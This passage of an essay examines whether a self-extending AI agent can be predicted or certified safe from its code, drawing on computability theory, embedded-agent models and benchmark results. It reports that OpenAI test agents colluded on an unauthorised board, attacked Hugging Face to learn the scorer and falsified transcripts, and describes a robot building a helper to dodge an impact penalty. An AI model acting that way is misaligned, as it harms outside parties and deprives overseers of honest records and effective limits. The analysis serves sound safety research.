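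One can try the same approach on the Goldbach program, with the statement "the vent is shut and every number tested so far has passed". This is true at the start, but proving that every step keeps it true requires proving that the next number will always pass, which is Goldbach's conjecture again.

Extra storage gives a program's existing instructions more room to work in without adding a new kind of step, so a proof that covers every step holds for any amount of storage. The first-day greenhouse code, for example, never switches the heater on above 20 degrees, however many disks the program has. The fourth premise of the argument from self-extension, that prediction from code needs a limit on the extensions, is therefore false for this code and for the doubling program. Exhaustive search does need a limit on storage, and nobody has a better method for the Goldbach program.

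### Every finite machine at once

The greenhouse program will have a finite amount of storage at any given time, so someone might object that an unlimited tape is irrelevant. If a finite check is possible for each amount, they might ask why we can't check them all. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about questions of this kind.

In logic, a structure is a collection of objects with relations between them, such as a set of servers in which some forward their logs to others. A first-order statement about a structure combines facts about its relations using "and", "or", "not", "every object" and "some object". An example is "If every server forwards its log to exactly one server, and no two forward to the same one, then every server receives a log." This is true in any finite network. With ten servers, for instance, the ten logs go to ten different servers, so every server receives one. The statement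 can fail in an infinite network, such as one where the servers are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each forwards to the next, so server 0 receives nothing.

Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the first-order statements that are true in every finite structure. But a procedure can list those true in every structure, finite or infinite, because Kurt Gödel had shown that each has a proof, and a computer can generate all proofs one after another. A procedure can also list the statements that fail in some finite structure, by trying larger and larger structures until it finds a counterexample.

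The proof translates the halting problem into logic. For any Turing machine M, we can write a first-order statement that describes a complete run of M, from its starting configuration to the moment it stops. The objects are moments of time and cells of tape, and the relations specify which symbol is in each cell at each moment, where the head is and what state M is in. If M stops, the record of its run is a finite structure in which the statement is true. If M never stops, no such structure exists, so the statement's negation is true in every finite structure. Suppose a procedure could list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. We could then solve the halting problem by running the procedure alongside M until either M stopped or the negation appeared on the list.

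Gumbau Mezquita uses this theorem to object to the halting machines of Melo and colleagues. A self-modifying system may not stay on the finite machine that somebody has checked, so a useful guarantee has to hold for whatever finite configuration comes next. But no procedure can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks finiteness alone solves the problem. If the grower limits the program to a thousand disks, a finite search is possible in principle, but without a limit there is no last configuration to check. However, the theorem is about a procedure that must handle every statement. Asking whether one program has one property involves a single statement, which may or may not have a proof. "The output is even at every memory size" can be proved in a few lines, while "The vent stays shut at every memory size" is Goldbach's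 conjecture, which remains unproved. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that the theorem rules out avoiding the problem by assuming a finite world. That is true for a universal verifier, but not for every program that might run on an unknown amount of hardware.

### Whether safety survives the next rewrite

Trakhtenbrot's theorem is long established. Gumbau Mezquita's preprint, which he archived on the Zenodo repository in June 2026, adds a theorem of its own about self-modification. The preprint has not been through peer review, so its steps need checking. (A note in it acknowledges help from AI models with structure and formal language.)

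The theorem starts with a fixed, computable rule that turns each program into its successor, and with a definition of which functions count as safe. It has three conditions:

- If two programs compute the same function, their successors must also compute the same function.
- A program that never answers counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

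Under these conditions, no procedure can decide for every program whether the rewrite leaves its status unchanged, meaning that it is safe both before and after or unsafe both times. The proof treats this as a property of the function a program computes. The program that never answers has this property and the safe program with an unsafe successor lacks it, so the property is not trivial and Rice's theorem applies.

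That proof is sound, but Gumbau Mezquita draws from it the stronger corollary that no algorithm can decide whether a program's successor will be safe, even when we know that the present program is. His example contradicts this. He counts a program as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and his rule produces a successor that keeps the old answer to 0 and runs forever on every other input. The example meets all three conditions, but the undecidable part is whether the present program is safe. Once we know that it is, we can tell that its successor won't be, because this rule never produces a safe successor.

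The corollary does hold for some other rules. Suppose today's version of the greenhouse program always keeps the vent shut, and the rewriting rule reads the description of a Turing machine from the log. The rule then installs a version that runs this machine and opens the vent if the machine halts. Today's version is clearly safe, but a method for deciding whether tomorrow's version is safe for every possible log would solve the halting problem. If the log describes the Goldbach search, tomorrow's version is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. So a guarantee that the present version is safe may not cover the next one.

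The doubling program is a counterexample to Gumbau Mezquita's claim that a lasting certificate of safety is possible only once a system's behaviour stops changing. A program counts as safe here if it answers every input with an even number, and each new version doubles every answer its predecessor would give. The original program multiplies its input by 2, the next version by 4, the one after that by 8, and so on. No two versions compute the same function, and the outputs need more and more storage, but a single short proof shows that every version is safe.

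This rule doesn't meet the theorem's third condition, because it never makes a safe program unsafe. Suppose we add an exception that if a program answers 2 when given 0, its successor must answer 1 to everything. A program that always answers 2 is then safe but has an unsafe successor, so all three conditions hold, and no procedure can decide what the rule does to every program. But every version descended from the doubling program answers 0 when given 0, so the exception never affects them, and the proof that they are all safe still works even though their behaviour never stops changing.

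In the preprint, Gumbau Mezquita also constructs a series of programs in which version *t* behaves correctly on every input from 0 to *t* and wrongly on all later ones. An inspector who tests version *t* only on inputs 0 to *t* will pass every version, although every version is unsafe. This is a good reason to distrust a finite set of tests, even if someone repeats it after every change. He then claims that any verifier that finishes must have this limitation because it can examine only a bounded part of the program's behaviour. That is true of a verifier that only runs the program on inputs, but not of one that proves from the code that every output ends in 0.

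He argues similarly that a second AI supervising the first must be at least as expressive as the system it checks, so its own reliability is just as hard to certify, and adding a third or fourth supervisor only moves the problem up a level. This follows if the supervisor has to judge any behaviour and can also rewrite itself, but not if it is a small, fixed program that only checks proofs. Such a checker only has to confirm that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones, and it can reject any proposed change that arrives without a valid proof. It doesn't have to find the proof that every version in the doubling series is safe, or work out what any version will print.

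## What changes when it acquires information, tools and outside machines

The second premise of the argument from self-extension is that an agent that extends itself is no longer the system the reader analysed. Extra storage gave this premise little support, because the same processor kept running the same code with more storage. A disk returns what the program wrote on it, but a weather service gives the program facts that were never in its code or memory, and a hired workshop does things that the code doesn't describe. Once the program uses outside information and tools like these, it is less obvious which system the first-day file describes.

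### Information from inside and from outside

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, such as a string of digits or the full contents of a memory, is the length of the shortest program that produces it, given unlimited working memory. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs at least ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 500 can be produced by a program that saves ten bits or more.

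Suppose the greenhouse laptop is sealed, with no thermometer, network or source of random numbers. Two years later, its first-day contents and the number of steps it has run are still enough to reproduce everything in its memory. Adding that number to a description of the first-day contents takes only about 60 bits, even for a billion billion steps. The search routine may have filled the disk with intricate code by then, but the first-day contents determined all of it.

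Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) gives a larger example, a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ competing organisms and prints the best one after a set number of generations. The winner's biology may look far more elaborate than the program, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no higher, because running the program produces it. If someone outside the program made a few million random changes during the run, the complexity would rise sharply, because an exact description would have to list them.

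A thermometer has a similar effect. With 256 possible readings and one reading a minute, the greenhouse program can take in up to 8 bits a minute, or about half a megabyte a year. Real readings carry much less information, because the temperature at noon is a good guide to the temperature a minute later. Even so, if the code fills 8 kilobytes, then within a few weeks the log could hold more information from the thermometer than the code holds from the grower.

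Yudkowsky was replying to people who used this fact to argue that an AI can't improve itself without a rich supply of outside information. They added that a program able to solve the halting problem for every machine up to a certain size must have roughly that much complexity itself. They concluded that an AI has to become more complex to solve more problems, and that a closed system can't become more complex.

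He accepts both facts but denies that the conclusion follows. Even if a feat requires high complexity, making a program more complex need not bring it any closer to that feat. Filling a disk with coin tosses raises its complexity as fast as possible without making the program more capable. A few hundred bits of physical law could, with enough memory and time, generate a simulated universe whose inhabitants do advanced mathematics. He also doubts that the outside world can supply much new mathematics. A closed system with unlimited memory could write out every sensory experience it might have, along with its reaction to each, so it could find any proof that it might have seen written in the sky. A light that flashed correct answers to the halting problem would help only a program built to rely on it. He concedes that a mind without senses would meet some limit, and suggests that the busy beaver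 problem for 100 states, of which the largest case anyone has solved has five, is beyond it.

This is a good reply about mathematical ability, but prediction depends on other kinds of information. Yudkowsky himself says that looking at the stars helps you work out where in the universe you are. A greenhouse program mostly needs that kind of knowledge from outside, such as tonight's temperature and the price of electricity.

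### What the code fixes

A reader of the sealed laptop's first-day contents has all the information there is, and only the calculation remains. Once the laptop has a thermometer, no amount of calculation will tell the reader what the weather is going to be. The code is then a rule F that assigns an action to every possible history of inputs:

*a*ₜ = F(*i*₁, *i*₂, … *i*ₜ).

After three readings, there are 256³, or 16,777,216, possible histories. The first-day file determines what the program would do after each of them, but not which one will occur. The proof that the heater never comes on above 20 degrees needs no readings because it covers every history, but forecasting the minute when the heater next comes on requires them.

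Tools make the missing information harder to supply. The greenhouse program doesn't choose what the thermometer measures, but if it can search the web, its inputs depend partly on its searches. Search results also vary far more than temperature readings. A page of 2,000 characters, each with 256 possible values, can take more than 10⁴⁸¹⁶ forms. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026), a formal treatment of agents that use tools to answer queries, describes an environment as stochastic once it includes resources whose responses the agent cannot predict or reproduce. Examples are a web service that returns different results for identical requests, a resource that other processes are changing at the same time, and a noisy physical actuator.

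Running a copy of the program is a much less reliable way to predict its behavior in such an environment. A copy that requests the forecast a minute after the original may receive a different one. If the program orders equipment, the copy could order it too, but the second order would change the events the copy was meant to predict. The predictor could instead give the copy made-up replies, but the prediction would then depend on how closely they matched the real ones.

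The program may also take in code from outside. Suppose the search routine downloads a new control program from a supplier and installs it. On a sealed laptop, the first version determined every later one, but the downloaded program may be longer than the whole first-day file and have nothing in common with it. The rule F still covers this case because it includes a response to every possible download. If the routine installs whatever arrives, however, the program becomes much like the machine that Alfonseca and colleagues assume, which can run any program it receives. Hardly any useful property then holds for every possible download. If the routine first requires a valid proof that the new program preserves a given property of the heater, that property continues to hold, whoever the supplier is.

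### Upgrades as advice

In *The Turing Machine Paradigm in Contemporary Computing*, Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann mathematically model computers that change while they are running. They had ordinary personal computers in mind, which run for years, receive input constantly, and get new software and hardware from their owners. The model's "site machine" has a permanent memory, ports for messages, and an operator who can switch it off, change any part of it, and switch it on again without losing data. A function γ(*t*) describes the upgrade, if any, at time *t*. In general, they write, this function is "non-computable and not known beforehand".

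Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann compare site machines with a Turing machine that reads and writes symbols forever and has access to what computer scientists call advice. An advice function assigns a finite text to each whole number. At time *t* the machine can request the text for any number up to *t*, and the text appears on a special tape in a single step. The advice may depend on the time but not on what the machine has read, and its length may grow no faster than a fixed power of *t*. Without these restrictions, someone could use the advice to supply ready-made answers to whatever problem the machine was working on.

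Site machines and interactive Turing machines with advice have been shown to perform exactly the same computations. To imitate a site machine, the Turing machine keeps a complete description of it on tape and updates the description as each input arrives. When the operator installs an upgrade, the Turing machine looks up that upgrade in the advice and continues. The same method works for a network whose members come and go, provided the network grows at a limited rate, because the advice can list every machine, upgrade and message delay.

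With the right advice, a fixed program can answer questions that no program can answer alone. The busy beaver result suggests how. Anyone who knows the longest that a five-state machine can run on a blank tape before stopping can tell whether a given one stops by running it for that long. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann use a similar method for programs of every length *n*, where the advice is the program of that length that runs longest before accepting its own text. A fixed program runs the advice program alongside the program being tested, each on its own text. If the advice program finishes first, the tested program will never accept. No program can compute the advice for every *n*.

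Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2001), in *Beyond the Turing Limit*, argue that interaction alone does not let a machine compute more than a Turing machine can, and that only changes from outside the program can do so. They also describe a sequence of finite-state machines, each of which eventually passes control and some of its state to the next. There may be no procedure for working out the next machine, in which case the only way to describe the sequence is to list its members. Even if a finite search establishes everything about the first machine, it may reveal almost nothing about the tenth.

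*Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (2024), a later work by the same pair, applies the idea to AI. It matches a language model with fixed weights to an interactive finite-state machine, and a lineage of evolving models to interactive Turing machines with advice. A complete copy of this year's weights does not give someone next year's, which may depend on data that nobody has yet collected.

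These results do not show that upgrading a computer lets it solve undecidable problems. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann say that they give no way to solve any particular undecidable problem chosen in advance. Their model can describe an evolving system only after it has changed, and an ordinary Turing machine can account for any finite stretch of the system's history. The model allows non-computable upgrades but does not show that real upgrades are non-computable. They also note that nobody has found a finite physical device that could supply non-computable information without limit. *Challenging the frontiers of computability*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, argues that a classical Turing machine can model what they propose quite elegantly.

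This disagreement makes little difference to the grower. A computable upgrade will still surprise her if the information needed to compute it is somewhere else. *On the Executability of Interactive Computation* (2016) treats such outside information, called advice, as a separate process that runs in parallel with the machine. In that model, the source code fully describes only one of the two interacting processes.

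Unlike a site machine, the greenhouse program chooses its own upgrades, using a routine in the first-day file. A reader of the file can therefore predict something about the choice, for instance that the program will take the cheapest offer that passes certain tests. But the reader needs outside information to predict what the cheapest offer will be and how the equipment will behave once it is running.

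### Where the agent ends

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann keep the machine separate from the operator who changes it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove that separation. In the usual theory of intelligent agents, an agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations, but its own calculations take place somewhere outside the environment. Orseau and Ring object that a real agent runs on hardware that the rest of the world can alter or destroy. In their framework, the environment computes the agent. At each step *t* it produces πₜ, the agent's entire program and memory, with a probability ρ that depends on everything that came before. The value of a history is

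V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) [*w*ₜ *u*(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)].

The sum is over all the forms the agent could take at step *t*. The function *u* measures how good the history is up to that point, and *w*ₜ is the weight given to that step. The programmers choose only π₁, which is also the only version with a length limit. After the first step, the environment determines the agent's size.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a grid of cells that switch on or off by a fixed rule, depending on their neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern, called its heart, that has to survive. Other patterns drift in from outside and can destroy it. A good starting arrangement might avoid them and end up far from its original square. Because every cell follows the same rule, nothing in the grid marks the boundary of the agent, and they write that this boundary "may quickly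 blur or disappear".

If we describe the greenhouse program in this way, the second premise is hard to deny. The first-day file is π₁, and what we call the agent two years later depends on how much of the greenhouse we include. The future may still be predictable, because anyone who knew both π₁ and ρ could calculate the probability of each outcome. But ρ is hard to find. Orseau and Ring's framework specifies precisely what a world-model would have to contain but doesn't provide one. Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the framework has no equation for ρ, and he quotes Orseau and Ring's admission that they lack insight into it.

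*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also places the agent inside a simulated environment, but gives it a region with a finite number of internal states. The region's size limits the agent's memory and computing capacity, just as a laptop with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ configurations. This limit no longer applies to the agent as a whole if it can keep notes or run calculations outside the region.

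The boundary matters in practice when someone limits what an agent may do. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). A robot on a grid receives a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. It receives a penalty if it becomes better able to reach a red button than if it had done nothing. On this grid, it can avoid the penalty by staying at least eight squares from the red button. The short corridor to the blue button passes closer than that, so the robot has to take a longer route.

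However, the robot can also build a second robot from parts lying nearby and send it down the short corridor. The second robot passes right next to the red button, but there is no penalty, because the formula measures only how quickly the first robot could reach it, and the first robot hasn't moved.

This works only if the first robot gives up some control. If the helper obeyed shouted orders, the first robot could get the red button pressed almost at once, which the formula would count as an increase in its ability. If the short corridor runs over the red button, sending the helper down it also brings a penalty, because the first robot could then get the button pressed just by waiting. The first robot still gains by building a helper with that layout, but the helper has to take the long way round. Armstrong also finds that a penalty for losing the ability to reach the red button still works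 when the robot can build helpers, so whether a limit keeps working depends on exactly what it restricts.

An obvious fix is to extend the limit to any helper the agent builds, but this requires defining a helper. In an earlier post, *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), Armstrong warned that an imperfect definition would give the agent an incentive to build something that falls just outside it. In the grid, even a boulder could act as a helper if the robot set it rolling towards the blue button.

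### A second heater

The greenhouse shows how a rule can hold for the original program but fail for the system it becomes part of. On the first day, the greenhouse has one heater and one bench thermometer. The grower wants no heater to come on while the bench thermometer reads above 20 degrees. Someone has proved from the code that the program never switches its heater on when the reading is above 20.

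The search routine then finds that heating the whole greenhouse for a few plants beside the draughty door is wasteful. It orders a small heater with its own thermometer and controller, and pays someone to install it by the door. The new controller uses the old thresholds, switching the heater on below 18 degrees and off above 20. On a bright, windy afternoon, the bench thermometer reads 23 and the one by the door reads 17, so the new heater comes on.

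The original code hasn't changed, and the reader's proof is still correct. The new controller follows the same rule using its own thermometer, but a heater has come on while the bench thermometer reads 23. On the first day, "the program never switches its heater on above 20" and "no heater comes on while the bench thermometer reads above 20" were equivalent, because the greenhouse had only one heater and only the program controlled it. The reader's world-model included that fact, and the program's purchase made it false.

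The grower can get a lasting guarantee without knowing what the program will buy. A cut-off switch still works if she fits it to the electricity supply for the whole greenhouse and keeps both the switch and the bench thermometer out of the program's reach. The switch then covers any number of electric heaters, whoever made their controllers, but not a gas heater. Alternatively, she could let the program install only heaters whose controllers check the bench thermometer. A proof would then have to cover the program's own actions and everything it sets up.

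The second premise is therefore true of the greenhouse as a whole but not of the program within it. The first-day code still describes that program exactly until somebody changes it. How much a reader can infer from the code about the whole greenhouse depends on whether the heating has to go through the program or something else the reader understands, such as the supply switch.

### One model with two harnesses

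Today's AI agents also combine a model with other software, called a harness, and the same model can perform very differently with different harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which players must work out the rules and goals for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives results, published on the same day, for OpenAI's leading model with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

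Those two scores come from different settings for how much reasoning the model does. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the Provider Adapter. At the low setting, it scored 17.5 and 98.0 per cent. The gap was therefore about 36 points at one setting and about 80 at the other, so someone who had seen only the Standard results could not have predicted the Provider Adapter scores by adding a fixed amount.

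OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when it could keep its reasoning and condense old conversations instead of losing them. The harness can also distort comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8 per cent.

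These results show that a model's weights are not enough to predict what an agent built on them can achieve. A complete description of the agent might still be enough, because the harness is ordinary code that a reader can examine before the run. People, not Astra, chose the harness in these tests. The scores are also averages of performance, so they provide little evidence of how well anyone could predict a particular move or prove a property of behaviour. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize acknowledges, whereas a weather service or a supplier does not come with a complete set of rules.

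A third set-up comes closer to self-extension, because it allowed Astra to write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what it observed. ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. These tools were new, but Astra built them from its weights, its harness and what it saw in the game. The tools therefore fall under the rule F if we count random draws as inputs, even though nobody could have listed them by looking at the weights.

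### Agents that were not isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large number of AI agents through a test of hacking ability, intending each to work alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had communicated with each other. It counted more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

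Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk but produced information for the others. A study of one isolated agent would not have covered this behaviour, even if it had been entirely correct about that agent. Its conclusions would have depended on the agent being isolated, just as the conclusions about the greenhouse depended on it having only one heater.

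It is also unclear whether to count the group as one agent or 1,200. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that the parts of a single agent may work against one another. In the July incident, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together. Predictions of how each agent would perform its own task would have missed what the agents did for the group, and nobody could have predicted the group's behaviour without first recognising that the group existed.

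The incident does not show that the agents' behaviour was unpredictable in principle. METR investigated what happened but did not test whether anyone could have predicted it from the weights, the harness and an accurate description of the surroundings. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, says the attack surprised her (Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). Her surprise is evidence of what a well-informed person expected, but a complete analysis might still have predicted the attack.

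METR's account has limits. Its data missed a small fraction of the activity, and the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. This is a problem for anyone who predicts an agent's behaviour from observation, which doesn't require the source code but does require records that the agent cannot alter.

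## Whether a predictor with fewer resources can keep up

The third premise of the argument from self-extension is that nobody knows in advance a limit on the extensions an agent will make. Physics may impose one. If the universe can hold only a finite amount of information, no agent's storage can exceed that amount, and an exhaustive search could in principle settle any question about its behaviour. But the predictor would have to run that search on hardware from the same universe.

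### The universe as a finite machine

Seth Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* derives limits on a system's computing speed and memory from two physical laws. A system whose energy is E above its lowest possible level can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations a second, where ħ, Planck's reduced constant, is about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A one-kilogram laptop that could use all its mass as energy for computing could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The number of distinct physical states a system can be in limits how many bits it can store.

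Lloyd calculates that all the matter that could have affected us since the Big Bang has performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations on at most 10⁹⁰ bits. Including gravity might raise the number of bits to 10¹²⁰, though he warns that a proper calculation has to wait for a quantum theory of gravity. For comparison, he estimated in the early 2000s that all the computers ever built had performed at most about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

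Hibbard uses the larger figure for memory in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, where he argues for defining AI agents only over finite sets. The limit grows with the square of the universe's age, so he allows 10¹²⁴ bits, which should be enough for the next trillion years. Every statement about an agent and its surroundings then concerns finitely many things, so a mechanical procedure can decide whether it is true. The procedure replaces "for every" with a list of claims joined by "and", and "there is" with a list joined by "or". With 256 possible thermometer readings, "for every reading, if it is above 20, the heater stays off" becomes 256 claims that a computer can check one at a time.

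Hibbard is right that undecidability disappears in such a universe. The third premise, read literally, is also false there, because the grower could write down a limit on the first day. Neither fact helps her predict anything. A claim about every possible state of the universe would become a list of up to 2 to the power 10¹²⁴ claims, but the universe has only 10¹²⁴ bits in which to store them. Hibbard accepts that the procedure may take too long to run, and adds that an agent inside a finite universe may have to look for ordinary proofs instead and may not find them.

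Lloyd's figures are also a minimum for simulating the whole universe exactly, so the simulating computer would have to be as large as the universe. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, report a related theorem that nobody can model the universe completely from within it. But the grower only wants to predict a greenhouse, and a program on forty servers uses almost none of the universe's matter. For her, the important comparison is between her computing power and the program's.

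### Shortcuts

Suppose each of the forty servers is as fast as the grower's laptop and is busy all day. If she predicts the program by running a copy on the laptop, she needs forty days to reproduce one day of its work. To keep up, she needs a method that reaches the answer in fewer steps than the program takes.

*On the computational complexity of algorithms* (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965) first proved the time hierarchy theorem, which rules out a method of this kind that works for all programs. The later, sharper form of the theorem applies to any time limit f(*n*), for inputs of length *n*, that a machine can count out for itself. For each such limit, there is a yes-or-no problem that a Turing machine can solve in about f(*n*) log f(*n*) steps, but that no Turing machine can solve in a number of steps that grows more slowly than f(*n*).

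The proof repeats the halting argument with a time limit. Suppose a program K can forecast whether any program will answer yes to a given input within f(*n*) steps, and K always needs far fewer steps than that. We can then write a program N that reads the text of a program, runs K to forecast whether that program will answer yes to its own text, and gives the opposite answer. Since K is fast, N finishes within f(*n*) steps. K's forecast is therefore wrong when N reads its own text.

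The theorem concerns the number of steps, not the time they take, so a predictor with a faster computer can still get ahead by running a copy of the program. It also allows shortcuts that work on particular programs. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a billion, one at a time, performs about a billion additions. The formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the same total, 500,000,000,500,000,000, in three operations. The three-bit machine that settles into alternating between 2 and 5 is just as easy to predict, because it holds 2 after every even-numbered step from the second onwards, including the billionth. Some shortcuts skip far more steps. Before it settles into its loop, one of the five-state machines in the busy beaver proof takes over 10²⁰ times as many steps as Lloyd attributed to all the computers in history.

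Proving a property of behaviour is often a shortcut too. The proof about the heater takes no more effort for forty servers running that code than for one laptop.

### A predictor against an evader

The greenhouse program has so far had nothing to gain from being hard to predict. Hibbard studied agents that do, using an endless version of the game of matching pennies. In each round, a predictor and an evader each write down 0 or 1 without seeing the other's current choice, though both can use the record of earlier rounds. The predictor wins the round if the symbols match, and the evader wins if they differ. If the evader's symbols are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and the predictor's are *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, then

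*x*ₙ₊₁ = *e*(*y*₁ *y*₂ … *y*ₙ) and *y*ₙ₊₁ = *p*(*x*₁ *x*₂ … *x*ₙ),

where *e* and *p* are the two players' programs.

The advantage goes to whichever player can work out the other's rule. For example, if an evader always writes the opposite of the predictor's previous symbol, a predictor that alternates between 0 and 1 will win every round from the second onwards. But an evader that knows the predictor is alternating can win every round.

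Hibbard's Proposition 1 relates this advantage to computing time. For any computable limit f(*n*) that increases with *n*, there is a single predictor that learns to predict every evader that, from some point on, needs fewer than f(*n*) steps to produce its *n*th symbol. Learning here means that the predictor makes only a finite number of mistakes against each evader. Similarly, there is a single evader that learns to escape every predictor that keeps within the limit.

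After *n* rounds, this predictor runs every program up to *n* bits long for f(*n* + 1) steps, giving each one the record of the predictor's past guesses. It rejects any program that does not reproduce the evader's moves so far, then guesses the next move of the first remaining program in alphabetical order. Once *n* is large enough, the evader's real program is among those that remain. From then on, each wrong program that comes earlier in the alphabet can cause at most one more mistake, because that mistake eliminates it. Only finitely many programs come earlier, so the mistakes eventually stop. The winning evader performs the same calculation about the predictor and writes the opposite of the guess it expects.

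Both of these champions can exist without contradiction because the proposition doesn't require either to beat the other. Each has to run a vast number of programs for f(*n* + 1) steps, so neither keeps within the limit itself. Hibbard concludes that the game is an arms race in computing resources, which a player always wins if it can simulate every possible opponent.

Simulating every opponent takes far more computation than any physical player has. Hibbard's example limit, f(*n*) = 2ⁿ, exceeds Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations once *n* is above 400, so he considers it reasonable to assume that it covers any sequence that something in our universe could generate. After 200 rounds, the predictor must run about 2²⁰¹ programs for 2²⁰¹ steps each, or about 10¹²¹ steps in total. If the evader moves once a minute, the predictor would need more operations within three and a half hours than the universe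 has ever performed. And if the evader's code also fills 8 kilobytes, the predictor won't run the right program until round 65,536, more than six weeks into the game. Hibbard acknowledges that nobody could build this predictor, and leaves open whether an efficient one exists.

The predictor needs most of its computing resources because it doesn't have the evader's code. A predictor that has the code can run that one program on the record of past guesses and ignore all other programs.

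Hibbard also ran experiments with players that had modest resources. Each player guessed its opponent's next move from a table of earlier move sequences, and the size of the table represented the player's computing power. The players normally started with tables of equal size. A player's table grew when the player won a round and shrank when it lost one. Another setting let total resources grow, so one player could gain without the other losing. Over a broad range of settings, one player eventually took all the resources and kept them.

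These experiments show that players who start such a contest as equals may not stay equal. They are weaker evidence that the larger computer wins in general, because the rules gave each winner more of what had helped it win, and both players relied on table lookup. A better method might make up for a smaller table. Hibbard counts algorithm quality as a computational resource, and often an important one.

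A player that chooses every move by tossing a fair coin wins half the rounds on average, however powerful its opponent is. In his experiments, Hibbard inserted occasional random choices to stop the games from repeating, and when he made them more frequent, neither player could win every round. His software used pseudo-random numbers, which a fixed rule generates from a starting value. A lookup table can't detect the rule, but a sufficiently powerful predictor can, because the rule is one of the programs on its list. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't let a predictor anticipate a truly random source.

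An agent might therefore choose to act randomly because something is predicting it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes how the agent could discover this by using its model of the world to work out that every available action was going to lose. The book's design lets an agent pick an action at random and keeps the environment from learning which actions it picked this way. This would make its exact actions unpredictable, but only among the options it draws from. For example, it would never randomly switch on the heater above 20 degrees if that were not one of the options.

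The grower's program gains nothing by playing this game against her as long as her forecasts do not affect its costs. It might gain by playing against an electricity supplier that raises the price whenever it expects the heater to come on. Hibbard finds versions of the game in financial markets, warfare and politics.

### How complex a general predictor must be

Hibbard's proposition adapts a lemma from the 2006 paper by Legg, who was mainly interested in how complex a predictor has to be. Legg gives the predictor unlimited time, storage and data. The predictor sees the beginning of a computable sequence of zeros and ones and has to guess the next digit, and its guesses don't affect the sequence.

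For any predictor *p*, we can construct a sequence that *p* gets wrong every time by making each symbol the opposite of what *p* predicts from the symbols before it. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of *p* and a short instruction to reverse its output, so the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is at most slightly greater than that of *p*. Suppose *p* can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits. It can't learn the sequence built from *p* itself, so that sequence must have a complexity of more than *n* bits, and *p* must therefore have a complexity of roughly *n* bits or more.

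Giving probabilities instead of definite guesses hardly helps. The sequence can always continue with the symbol to which *p* gives the lower probability, so *p* does no better than a coin toss.

Legg then shows that beyond a certain level, nobody can find these predictors by proof. Suppose a program searches through every proof that follows from some consistent set of axioms until it finds a proof that a particular predictor can learn all sequences of complexity up to *n*, then prints that predictor. The program can be short, because apart from a fixed part it only has to contain the number *n*, which takes about 20 bits if *n* is a million. The program would then be a short description of the predictor it prints. But a predictor this powerful has a complexity of about *n* or more, so for large *n* the search never succeeds, although suitable predictors exist. Legg estimates that the limit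 is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and machine, and concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

These theorems are about predictors that see only the sequence and can learn to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity. A reader of source code has an easier task. Legg's first lemma is that anyone with the program that generates a sequence can predict it perfectly by running it. Even without the program, a simple predictor can sometimes learn a very complex sequence. For example, if a million random digits come before an endless run of zeros, a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the first million symbols.

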